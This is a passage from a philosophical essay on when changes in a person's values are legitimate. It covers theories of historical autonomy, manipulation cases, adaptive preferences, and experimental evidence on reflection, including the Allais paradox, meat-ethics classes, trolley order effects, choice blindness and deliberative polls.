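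Most of this work is about autonomy, or self-government. In *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, Christman explains why an account of autonomy has to include people's histories. On a common liberal view, someone's freedom depends only on what stands in the way of their decisions, not on the forces that formed the person. A woman trained by a cult to want only what the cult allows would then be perfectly free.

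### Whether the person would have resisted

*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes Christman's original test, which has three conditions. First, the person did not resist the development of a desire when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, the lack of resistance is not due to factors that inhibit self-reflection. Third, the reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

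Suppose a woman loves gardening because she spent her childhood summers helping an uncle who praised her work, and she never thought about how the praise was affecting her. If she would not have minded had she noticed, her love of gardening is her own. Suppose instead that the uncle frightened her with stories about what happens to lazy girls. If she would have resisted had she seen what the fear was doing to her, her love of gardening fails the test, however much she enjoys it now. It also fails if she would have gone along only because she was too scared to think.

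The test requires much less than complete information, since the person only has to attend to the process that produced the change. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993), Christman's reply to Mele, extends the test from desires to values and character traits. But it isn't clear who should attend to the process. A six-year-old girl may have no opinion about praise, and the opinions of the adult she becomes are partly a product of her upbringing.

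Christman later had the person reflect in the present. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes this version, which comes from Christman's book *The Politics of Persons* (2009). The person reflects on a value in various conditions, with an adequate description of how they acquired it and nothing distorting their reflection. The value is their own if they would not feel alienated from it. Being alienated from a value means feeling and judging that it has no place in an acceptable story of one's life.

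Quante objects that alienation can be mild or deep. Most people have reservations about some of their values, so if mild alienation counts, Christman's test is too demanding. If only deep alienation counts, Quante thinks it is too weak. A lawyer who resents how his father pushed him into law, but can't imagine doing anything else, might pass or fail depending on which kind of alienation Christman means.

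Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, raises a more serious problem. How people respond to the story of their past depends on their present psychology. Victims of thorough brainwashing may learn exactly what was done to them and feel no alienation. The revised test solves the problem of the six-year-old but again allows self-ratification.

### Identical minds with different pasts

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth has thought carefully for years about how to live, and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to secretly give Beth the same values and remove any competing ones. Beth wakes up eager to get to the office, and when she reflects on her new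 priorities, she fully approves of them.

Weimer calls such pairs "psychological twins". Ann and Beth now want the same things, approve of the same things and would respond to the same arguments. Any test based only on their present attitudes, such as whether those attitudes cohere, must give the same result for both. Most people think that Ann governs herself in her devotion to work and Beth does not, and if that is right, the difference must lie in Ann and Beth's pasts.

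Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her mental life, including her capacities to assess and revise her values. They also left her practically unable to shed the new values, because nothing in her new psychology would lead her to create the conditions for losing them. Ann may find her values equally hard to shed, but she did not acquire them through such bypassing.

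The philosopher Harry Frankfurt rejects this approach. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes his view that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt was discussing whether people are responsible for what they do, so he could consistently say that the dean wronged Beth and that the new Beth is still responsible for how she spends her days.

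In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) defends a similar position using another of Mele's stories, in which manipulators turn a woman into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. Talbert argues that if she maliciously hurts someone, it is reasonable to blame her, because blame responds to ill will and her ill will is real. But her victim could blame her and still think that the manipulators did something terrible to her. Talbert's argument is about how to treat people after a change, so even if it succeeds, it does not show that the change was acceptable.

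Manipulators can also change someone just by removing values. De Marco (2021), in *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion*, describes Matt, who has worked for years to put his daughter before his own selfish wants. While he sleeps, scientists erase his parental values and leave everything else alone. In the morning he takes out a loan for a new car instead of paying for her education. He acquired every value he acts on in an ordinary way, so a theory based only on how people acquired their values gives no reason to object. De Marco proposes that such theories should also consider whether bypassing has made some values stronger relative to others. The point also applies outside brain surgery. If someone becomes ruthless, it may be more useful to ask what used to restrain their ambition than where it came from.

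### Sour grapes

Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what people think they can get. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people have adjusted to a restricted set of options.

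Elster distinguished unnoticed adaptation from deliberate character planning. Suppose two men fail to get a promotion. One gradually comes to feel that senior jobs are for bores, without noticing that disappointment is causing this. The other admits that he still wants the job, sees that wanting it will make him miserable, and sets out to enjoy the free time his present job allows. Both end up content, but only the second has helped shape what he wants. Elster observed that people who adapt without noticing tend to think less of what they cannot have, while character planning tends to make people think more of what is available to them.

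He also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. If a man prefers the country while he lives there, the city after he moves there, and the country again after he moves back, he is adapting to his circumstances. If he has tried both and now prefers the city wherever he lives, he has probably learned from experience. But a preference can also persist because of lasting damage. For example, a woman who could not go to school as a girl may not want an education even when she is offered one at forty.

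Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum later applied the idea to poverty, arguing that people who have always been deprived may complain very little and that governments shouldn't take this as a sign that all is well. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) note that feminist and critical race scholars likewise refuse to take preferences formed under structural inequality at face value, including preferences about work, care and obedience.

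Adapting can be good for people, however. Someone who loses a leg does well to stop longing to be a sprinter, and it hardly matters whether they planned the change. Donald Bruckner argues in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that people can have good reason to act on adaptive preferences if they would endorse them on reflection. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader is concerned only with preferences that are incompatible with basic flourishing, that people formed in bad conditions, and that they would probably give up in better ones. Her definition separates the person who lost a leg from the woman without schooling, but it relies partly on a standard of flourishing, while Bruckner relies on reflective endorsement. Neither judges a preference solely by how it came about.

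### When power teaches its own justification

A peasant might believe that the nobles are fit to rule because priests whom the nobles appoint have told him so since childhood. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a "critical theory test" for such beliefs in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). A belief passes if people would still accept it knowing that the power it justifies had led them to accept it. If the peasant would lose confidence in his belief on learning why the priests preach it, his acceptance does nothing to justify the nobles' rule.

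A suspicious cause does not prove the belief false, since the priests might happen to be right. Williams's test does not depend on the belief being false, because it assesses how much the peasant's acceptance counts in the nobles' favour. If the nobles produced his consent, they cannot cite it as independent support, because it only reflects their own power. Williams was discussing beliefs, but the test can also be applied to values such as obedience.

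A devout peasant might learn all this and still pass the test by replying that God chose the nobles to spread the truth. A defender of the test could say that he doesn't fully understand his situation until he has met peasants elsewhere who believe just as firmly in different lords. That seems fair, but someone then has to decide how much he must learn before his answer counts. The test also has to leave room for ordinary teaching. Universities, for example, encourage students to value universities, and many graduates would still do so after thinking about why.

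### Choosing what one cannot yet appreciate

These tests can be applied after a change, but people also have to decide whether to undergo one. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that they cannot decide this in the usual way, by estimating how good and how likely each possible outcome is and choosing the option with the best prospects. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Existing vampires all recommend it, but nobody can know what it is like without becoming one, and becoming one changes what a person cares about. The human therefore cannot judge how good it would be, and the vampires' enthusiasm may only reflect their changed values. Paul thinks having a first child is similar.

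She suggests that people can instead choose by asking whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. This makes the choice possible but does little to protect against bad changes, because curiosity about a new self could lead someone to join a cult as easily as to have a child.

In *Aspiration* (2018), Callard argues that people often work their way towards new values and don't usually have to leap into them. A student taking a course in classical music, for example, can't yet hear what is good in a symphony but suspects that she is missing something. Callard calls her reason for taking the course "proleptic", meaning that she acts on her anticipation of a value that she will grasp properly only if she succeeds. She may have to rely on other motives in the meantime, such as wanting to please her teacher. Callard contrasts her with a student who takes the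 course only to impress rich friends and already understands everything she hopes to get from it.

If acting rationally required fully understanding one's reasons, the student's efforts would make no sense given her present tastes. Callard explains how such efforts can be rational, and her account also fits the common verdict on Daniel, who had an inkling that he was missing something. But inklings can be wrong. A recruit to a cult may feel that the members know something she cannot yet see, and work for months to see it too. We could say that music is worth loving and the cult's leader is not, but then we are judging the change by the value of its result. We could also point out that the student can drop the course whenever she likes.

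### Keeping the ability to change course

Ammann develops this second answer with a criterion based on how far the person steered the change and could have corrected its course. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* takes its distinction between legitimate and illegitimate changes from political philosophy, where a government may be legitimate because of how it gained power and still govern badly. People can have more or less control over a change, so there can be many borderline cases like Finley's.

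A person can have a great deal of control over acquiring a desire but very little over whether it persists. Weimer recounts Mele's story of Alice, an addiction researcher who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study addiction first-hand. She succeeds, then realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought. She now judges it best to get rid of her desire for heroin, but finds that she can't. Alice developed the desire autonomously, but Mele denied that she was autonomous in continuing to have it. He proposed that a person is autonomous in continuing to have a desire only if they can shed it or don't rationally judge it best to do so.

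The ability to stop cannot always be essential, though. A drinker might check into a clinic that will not let him leave for thirty days because he knows he will want to. He is arguably still in control, since he chose to be confined, but a recruit might also choose to sign away her right to leave a cult. The difference seems to be that the drinker knows what he has agreed to, and that the clinic aims to leave him more able to run his own life.

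Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some changes for the better, such as making everyone peaceful instantly at the press of a button. She thinks giving up legitimacy for such benefits would risk much worse outcomes. This is a sensible precaution, since many people have been wrongly sure that the changes they wanted to impose were harmless, but it does not show that the peaceful world would be worse.

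People can also lose the ability to change course even when no one interferes with them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has described how simple measures can crowd out richer values. A student who came to university out of curiosity may start to follow her grades closely. She then pays attention to whatever affects them and comes across less that might have reminded her why she came. She is still free to change course, but she is less and less likely to notice that she has a reason to.

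### Upbringing and manipulation

Young children choose hardly any of the influences on them. If a change in values must be self-determined to be legitimate, then nobody's first values are legitimate, and people use those values to judge everything they encounter later.

Mele responds by requiring only that people lack a bad history, not that they have a good one. He imagines Athena, an adult who magically comes into existence with a full set of values and the power to drop any of them at once. He thinks her values can be her own even though she has no past. A child's first values can also be the child's own, because nobody overrode earlier values to produce them.

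Michael McKenna, another philosopher of free will, thinks it is "just dumb luck" which values children start with, so it cannot matter how they got them. Mele answers with the example of Mickey, a kind little boy who is just about old enough to be responsible for some of what he does. Manipulators replace his values overnight with those of a rascal, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned a little from the consequences of his actions, so he had some control over what he was becoming. This is plausible, but the example may seem convincing partly because it involves strangers tampering with a sleeping child. If Mickey had moved to a school full of bullies and become one of them over a year, it would be harder to say whether the change was his own, and children change this way far more often.

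One can also judge an upbringing by whether it leaves a child able to question the attitudes it gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes the intuition that someone whose education deprived her of this ability is governed by her "programmers". A girl whose parents teach her to be kind, and answer her when she asks why, has not chosen kindness either, but she can reconsider it later. *Cognitive gene enhancements and the capitalist meritocracy* explains that relational theories hold that relationships can support a person's autonomy as well as undermine it, so dependence on other people is not in itself the problem.

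This answer relies on a distinction between teaching and indoctrination, which is hard to draw without already assuming which influences are acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general problem for historical accounts. They tend to rely on the idea of autonomy they are meant to explain when they separate reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it.

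Mele's term "bypassing" is more descriptive than "manipulation", and it fits overnight brainwashing well. It is less clear how it applies to hymns and stirring speeches, which affect people partly through their feelings and partly by giving them something to think about. Falling in love can also rearrange a person's values without much critical assessment, and few people think of it as an injury.

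Perhaps manipulation is bad because another person is behind it. Garnett (2015) sets out an argument against this: if people can be free even though natural forces have shaped them completely, "what can it matter who or what is pulling the strings?" One reply, which *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference* explores, is that autonomy requires independence from other people as well as control. If a brain tumour had made Beth work twelve hours a day, she would have had no more control over the change than she had over the one the dean caused, but nobody would have interfered with her. That difference explains why she could resent the dean and not the tumour. But the absence of interference doesn't make the tumour's effects acceptable, so interference cannot be the only thing that makes a process bad.

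### A good process with a cruel result

Suppose that over several years a man comes to enjoy torturing kittens, even though he had a kind upbringing, reads widely, listens to people who disagree with him and could stop the change at any point. We would suspect that something had gone wrong, but these tests might not reveal it.

*Two Ways to Frustrate a Desire* discusses the claim that autonomous thought has no value in itself when someone uses it to form or sustain a desire like this. If the claim is true, the value of a good process depends partly on where it leads. McKenna's account of children also considers the content of values, since he thinks some values are so objectionable that they impair a child's moral agency.

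Most defenders can answer more simply that the process determines whether the man's cruelty is his own, or whether anyone wronged him by bringing it about, but not whether cruelty is good. Other people may still take the kittens away. Ammann explicitly separates the legitimacy of a change from its moral quality. This position is consistent, but it means that a process test covers only part of what makes a change acceptable.

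The opposite case supports the same conclusion. De Marco retells Mele's story of Paul, a selfish father. Scientists give him the values of a devoted father overnight. Paul is surprised, but he embraces his new concern for his daughter and borrows money to send her to college. His daughter can be glad he changed and still think nobody had the right to change him.

### What an investigator could observe

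Process tests seem easier to apply than tests that require complete information, because causes often leave evidence. Witnesses may know whether a group drugged its members or took away their passports. For Ammann's criterion, an investigator could find out how many people tried to leave and what happened to them. She could look for adaptive preferences by offering people options they had lacked and seeing whether they came to want those options. To apply Williams's test, she could tell people how they came to accept a belief and then ask whether they still accept it, though her account would have to be accurate.

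Other parts are much harder to observe. Nobody can go back and draw the gardener's attention to her uncle's praise, so Christman's original question has to be answered indirectly. Doris (2018) reports in *Précis of Talking to Our Selves* that people are routinely mistaken about the origins of their behaviour, so the gardener's memory of having taken to gardening freely is weak evidence. The same problem affects Elster's distinction, because a man who drifted into contentment may sincerely remember having planned it.

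Comparing groups of people may help show how a change in values came about. Kanwal and Tran describe research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it and the rejected option less, most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Such studies can show that a kind of influence is common and when it is strongest. They are less useful for establishing why a particular person changed, since that person may have had several reasons at once.

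Observation also cannot determine the standard. Baumann (2008) argues that a theory of autonomy must be informed by the facts of social life and must describe a condition worth having. The facts count against any theory that requires people's values to be free of others' influence, since nobody's are. But suppose a boarding school taught its pupils to value obedience by keeping them too tired to argue. New parents are often too tired to argue as well, and they come to love their babies. An investigator could learn from the school's records how little the pupils slept, but not why exhaustion should discredit the value they place on obedience and not the parents' love.

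## What experiments show about people who reflect

Researchers can test whether people's answers change after they read an argument, spend an hour in discussion or attend a weekend of briefings, although no experiment can give people complete information or unlimited time. Researchers can also check whether the change lasts, whether it depends on the order in which people read or heard the arguments, and whether people who disagreed end up closer together.

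### Revising a choice to fit a rule

The oldest of these experiments grew out of a 1952 disagreement between the French economist Maurice Allais and the American statistician Leonard Savage about how to choose between gambles. Suppose someone will draw one of a hundred tickets. You first choose between gambles A and B, and then, separately, between C and D.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
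|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A because it makes them rich for certain. They also choose D, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the bigger prize. This combination violates Savage's theory. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so on his view they shouldn't affect either choice. The two problems are otherwise identical, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D. Savage called this requirement the sure-thing principle.

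The same point follows if a person ranks gambles by their average utility, where the utility *u* of a prize measures how much she wants it. With prizes in millions, preferring A to B means that

*u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.89 *u*(1) + 0.01 *u*(0).

Subtracting 0.89 *u*(1) from both sides leaves 0.11 *u*(1) > 0.10 *u*(5) + 0.01 *u*(0). Adding 0.89 *u*(0) to both sides then gives the condition for preferring C to D.

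Savage himself chose the forbidden combination when Allais put such a problem to him. He thought it over, changed his second choice, and wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), "I have corrected an error". Allais thought the original choices were not an error, because only A offers certainty and a prudent person may reasonably give it extra weight.

In "Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?" (1974), described in Mongin (2019), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried to find out whether Allais or Savage was right. They gave 29 people problems like these. People who had followed Savage's principle then read an argument for Allais, and people who had broken it read an argument for Savage. When they chose again, 17 of the 29 chose Allais's way. In a second experiment, 39 other people rated the arguments before making any choices. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but then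 mostly chose as Savage recommended. Slovic and Tversky did not know how to reconcile the two results.

These samples were tiny and the money was imaginary. A later study repeated the experiment with 147 people and paid them according to their choices. At first, 60 of them broke Savage's principle, and 32 of those changed to obeying it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who obeyed it at first, 33 changed to breaking it after reading the case for Allais. Reflection changed what 65 people did, but the overall share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after.

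In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked whether people break rules that they accept. They showed six rules to 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. One was transitivity, which says that if you choose A over B and B over C, you will choose A over C. Participants could let a rule make a later choice for them or make the choice themselves. Either decision could affect their pay, which gave them a reason to be sincere. On average, about 85% adopted each rule. To check that people weren't agreeing to whatever they saw, the experimenters also offered a reversed version of each rule, such as one that chooses C over A in the case above, and only about 10% adopted those.

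The participants then chose between gambles that the experimenters had picked to tempt them into breaking the rules. People who had adopted a rule broke it at least as often as people who had not (30% of the time against 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance). Finally, the participants saw each rule they had broken next to the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, give up the rule, do both or do nothing. In 47% of 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they gave up the rule, and in 37% they did nothing.

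Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by the person's own standards. But the results vary widely between rules. People changed their choices to fit transitivity in 66% of conflicts, but did so for independence, a close relative of Savage's principle, in 34%. They left 47% of the conflicts with independence unresolved. Unresolved conflicts are hard to interpret because some participants were probably tired. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts, people left 33% of the first ones they saw unresolved and 65% of the last.

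Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data one rule at a time. They found that people revised their choices to fit the ordinary rule more readily than to fit its reversed version for only two rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second rule says, for example, that if you pick coffee when the menu offers coffee, tea and juice, you should not switch to tea because the juice has run out. A new experiment on this rule with 451 people online confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine suspect that people often cannot see that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when someone points it out.

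Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, worried instead that the reversed rules might have made the ordinary ones look good by comparison. The original experiment also didn't show people why they might want to break a rule. So they left out the reversed rules and displayed what both gambles would pay for every number that might come up. In one problem, the first gamble gives a 62% chance of winning at least €9 and the second a 58% chance, and each gives a 20% chance of €30. Under a rule called stochastic dominance, people should take the first. But for twenty of the hundred numbers, the first gamble pays nothing and the second pays €30, so someone who wants to avoid regret might knowingly take the second.

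Participants could revise anything, whether or not it conflicted with a rule. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as intentional if the person kept breaking the rule and did not endorse that rule in the end. Roughly 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional, and intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for every rule except stochastic dominance. They could classify about half of their participants, and 52% of those rejected at least one rule.

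Together, these studies suggest that people sometimes revise a choice because it conflicts with a principle they accept, as we would expect from Michael Smith's account of deliberation. But whether they give up the choice or the principle depends on which principle it is, how easily they can see the conflict, and which reasons the experimenter presents.

### Arguments about eating meat

Someone can change her mind about a gamble without caring about anything new. Moral arguments seem more likely to affect what people care about for its own sake, but most studies of them only ask people their opinions. A student may tell an ethics lecturer what the lecturer seems to want to hear. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) looked at what students bought for lunch as well as their opinions.

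Researchers assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study either the ethics of eating meat or the ethics of giving to charity. Each group read an article on its topic, could watch a video, and spent 50 minutes discussing it with a teaching assistant. Later, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52% of the larger purchases in both groups contained meat. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

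That is a striking effect for one reading and one discussion. The students had no reason to think that their choice of sandwich would please their teachers, so the receipts are better evidence than the questionnaire. But the researchers had receipts for only a minority of the students and could not tell which part of the teaching had caused the effect.

*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021) repeated the first study with 730 students in three more classes. Every student read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels, and half also watched an advocacy video with footage from factory farms. The share who thought it unethical to eat factory-farmed meat rose from 37% to 54%, and meat fell from 30% of purchases to 23%. This time no comparison group studied something else, so the study could not rule out that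 students would have eaten less meat that month anyway. It is more useful as support for the first study than by itself.

Students changed their minds after reading and talking, and adding the video made no detectable difference. This matters for accounts such as Brandt's, which require people to represent the facts vividly, because it is hard to think of a more vivid representation of a factory farm than footage of one. But one such result does not show that vividness is unimportant. Reading Rachels may have been vivid enough, or the footage may have put some students off the people showing it.

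It is also unclear whether the students' values changed. Rachels argues that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and that enjoying the taste of meat is not a good enough reason for the pain factory farms cause. Most students probably accepted the first claim beforehand. A student who stops buying burgers after reading him may have learned what her existing concern about cruelty requires, as Hume's man learns that the fruit is not what he took it for. Another may have begun to care about chickens, and their receipts would not show the difference.

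It is also uncertain how long the effect lasted. *Scientific American* reported that it lasted for weeks. According to Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, which reported an early version of the first study, students showed no sign of going back to meat during the two months they were monitored. Two months is long enough to rule out a passing mood. But a student could easily keep up a new habit for a term and drop it when she moves home for the summer, and then nobody would say that she had come to value animals the way Daniel came to love jazz.

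### Whether the order matters

Experimenters can easily test whether reflection on a short series of questions is path-dependent. They put the same cases to different people in different orders and compare their answers. Daniel's reflection can't be tested this way because nobody can rerun his life.

The usual cases involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one version, you can save them by turning the trolley onto another track, where it will kill one person. In another, you can save them only by pushing a large man into its path. Many people think turning the trolley is permissible and pushing the man is not. But someone who has just condemned the push may notice that both acts kill one person to save five, and judge the turn more harshly than if she had considered it first.

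Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases affected professional philosophers about as much as it affected two comparison groups, even though philosophers have practised on such cases for years. The order also affected which general principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine of the double effect, which says roughly that it can be worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it.

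Learning could explain why people's answers to the second case depend on the first, but it is a poor explanation of why order also affected their principles. A defender of the philosophers could say that seeing the push first might teach people something about the turn that they would otherwise miss. But everyone had seen all the cases by the time they were asked about the principles. If learning were the only cause, people who learned the same things in a different order should reach the same conclusions.

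A later experiment matters more for a theory of reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider "different variants of the scenario or different ways of describing the case". They also tested the effects of wording, using a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. People are more likely to support a programme when told that it will certainly save 200 of them than when told that 400 will certainly die. The philosophers were as susceptible to order and wording as academics from other fields, and the delay did not reduce these effects. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, being familiar with the cases or claiming to be an expert on them did not help either, and other researchers have since confirmed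 the findings.

This counts against the hope that a little more ordinary thought will remove the influence of how a question was first presented, though more thought still might. The delay was short, and being told to consider other descriptions is different from working through them with someone who disagrees. The cases were also hard ones that pull people both ways. Nobody has found that the order of cases leads philosophers to approve of clear wrongs such as torturing cats. But where a person's values are mixed or weakly held, Carlsmith's guess that the outcome of reflection is sensitive to where it starts looks right, even for very small differences in starting point.

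### Defending answers one never gave

All these studies rely on people's reports of what they think when they reflect. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test how far such reports can be trusted. Participants filled in a paper survey on a clipboard, marking how far they agreed with statements about moral principles and current controversies. One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale. As participants turned the pages, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed different wording underneath. The e-mail statement now read that such monitoring ought to be permitted, and because the participant's mark was still beside it, the survey recorded the opposite opinion.

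The experimenters then asked people to explain their answers. Each survey contained two reversals, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Many of them argued clearly and coherently for the view they had rejected a few minutes earlier.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have found it in many kinds of choice, and that people sometimes like an option more a few seconds later because they believe they chose it. This is self-ratification on a very small scale, because the experimenter's trick produces the approval that the person sincerely offers as his own.

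Some of Hall's participants may have been too polite to complain, or may have misread the statement the second time. Others may have had no firm opinion on surveillance, which would explain why they could argue either side. Few people would be fooled about whether they wanted children. But the experiment does show that a fluent defence of a value, such as Elsa might give when explaining why jazz matters to her, is weak evidence that the person holds it, and weaker evidence that they came to hold it for the reasons they give.

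An advocate of reflective endorsement could rightly reply that explaining an answer on request isn't careful reflection, and that the standard doesn't count every passing approval. Anyone who uses the standard therefore has to find out whether an approval is stable, for example by asking again on another day in different words.

### Whether people converge

Political scientists have tested something closer to real deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a method developed by James Fishkin of Stanford University, organisers survey a random sample of the public and then bring them together. The participants read briefing materials that are supposed to be balanced, discuss the issues in small moderated groups, and question experts. They then retake the survey in private. Nobody asks them to reach agreement, so if their views converge, it is not because the procedure required it.

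The best-known recent example is America in One Room, in which 523 registered voters spent a long weekend in 2019 discussing immigration, health care, the economy and taxes, the environment, and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on these voters and on a control group of 844 people who answered the surveys but did not attend. Before the weekend, Republicans and Democrats were extremely far apart on 26 of 49 proposals. Stanford News reports that they were closer on 22 of those 26 afterwards, and that the movement was statistically significant on 19.

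This is the best evidence in the group that people with opposed views can move towards each other when they reflect together, but it is about the average member of each party. A gap between averages can shrink by half and still be wide, and it can shrink while some individuals move further apart. The proposals were also policies, and people can agree on a policy without agreeing about what matters. A Republican who learns how a visa scheme works may support it to help the economy, while a Democrat supports it to help the migrants.

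Larry Diamond, one of the organisers, told Stanford News that participants "began to see one another as human beings" and developed empathy, as when low-income people talked with corporate executives. If he is right, part of what changed may have been whom they cared about. The result would also have depended on who was in the room, and on the organisers' decision to have strangers meet in person rather than just read about each other. Someone who thinks most clearly alone might regard the friendly atmosphere of the weekend as a pressure that good reflection should exclude.

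The convergence does not seem to have lasted. PolicyEd (2022), an educational website, says that participants were more likely to moderate their views in the short run, and asks readers why they "ultimately went back to their old views". But Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed the participants for about a year and found that their voting intentions and actual votes differed from the control group's, which they attribute to a lasting increase in political engagement.

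The return to old views can be interpreted in two ways. The weekend may have shown what these people would think under better conditions, before the partisan news and like-minded friends of ordinary life undid the change. Or the weekend may have distorted their views, and they recovered their own opinions once they got home. The surveys fit both interpretations equally well, so to choose between them we have to judge which setting is better to think in.

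Other studies show less sign of convergence. After the second class on meat, students who had all read the same argument and taken part in the same kind of discussion were still split almost evenly on whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong. In the repetition of Slovic and Tversky's experiment, arguments moved people in both directions and left the group as divided as before. That experiment showed each person only the argument against their own choice. Neither it nor any of the other studies shows what would happen to people who went through every argument on both sides until they had nothing to add.

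### Calling a revision a correction

The conditions in these experiments are far from those that philosophers describe. Brandt expected unfounded desires to fade with repeated reflection over time, and a class or a weekend is too short to test that. Railton's Lonnie-Plus knows everything about himself, whereas the Ohio State students knew only the odds of a few gambles. A philosopher who thinks that fully informed people would agree can therefore say that the people who disagreed in these experiments had not finished thinking, and one who thinks they would not agree can say the same about any agreement reached over the weekend. Experiments under modest conditions could still make one of these predictions more believable by showing whether disagreement steadily shrinks as conditions improve, but nobody has yet run such a series.

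Even a longer experiment would leave a second difficulty. The experimenter observes only that a person's answer changed, and calling the change a correction gives the second answer more authority than the first. Nielsen and Rehbeck's key assumption is that a person who revises her answers to make them consistent shows that the original was a mistake. They defend it on the grounds that by then she has strictly more information about what her rules and choices imply.

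That is a sensible defence, and close to Sobel's reason for preferring desires that are formed with an accurate view of their objects. But their own data show that it is incomplete. When participants who had adopted one of the reversed rules saw that their choices conflicted with it, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 20% of cases. They had as much new information as anyone else, but few readers will conclude that their original, sensible choices were mistakes.

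The problem was worse in Nielsen and Rehbeck's second experiment, run online with 500 people, which used only the independence rule and its reverse. People changed their choices to fit the proper rule in 31% of the cases where the two conflicted, and they did the same for the reversed rule, also in 31% of cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck attributed this to noisy, inattentive answers, and found that people who understood the instructions better were more likely to adopt the proper rule. That might be a reason to count only the revisions of people who understand what they are doing, but understanding did not clearly favour the rule at the last stage. Participants with below-average scores on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to bring their choices into line with the independence rule as to give it up, while those with above-average scores were about equally likely to do either.

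Mongin proposes using experiments to identify rational subjects, counting as rational those whose final choices agree with the rules they endorse. He cites a doctoral thesis that tried this and found that more of the consistent subjects endorsed a rule like Allais's than one like Savage's. An economist who hoped to vindicate Savage might then argue for a different test of who is rational, but that argument would be about what makes someone's judgement worth following, which data on how people choose would not decide.

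Savage's own case shows how little we can tell from observation alone about whether a change of preference was rational. He admitted that he still felt some attraction to his original choices after he had reasoned his way out of them. By Brandt's standard, a liking for certainty looks rational if it persists however clearly someone thinks about it, and Savage overruled it for the sake of a theory. By Smith's standard, he was right to overrule it if the principle made better sense of his preferences as a whole. Even if Savage had told an interviewer everything he felt about the four gambles, the interviewer would still have had to decide which of his feelings were mistaken.

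## What historical evidence can show about changes of values

The experiments on reflection lasted between a few minutes and a few months. A society can take generations to change its values, and in that time its members encounter far more arguments and experiences than any researcher could arrange. British attitudes to slavery are the usual example. In 1780 Britain had no organised campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an act to free the slaves in most of the empire.

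People who cite this change as a triumph of reflection may be making any of three claims:

1. Argument and information caused the change.
2. People would have made the change if they had reflected under better conditions.
3. The change was an improvement.

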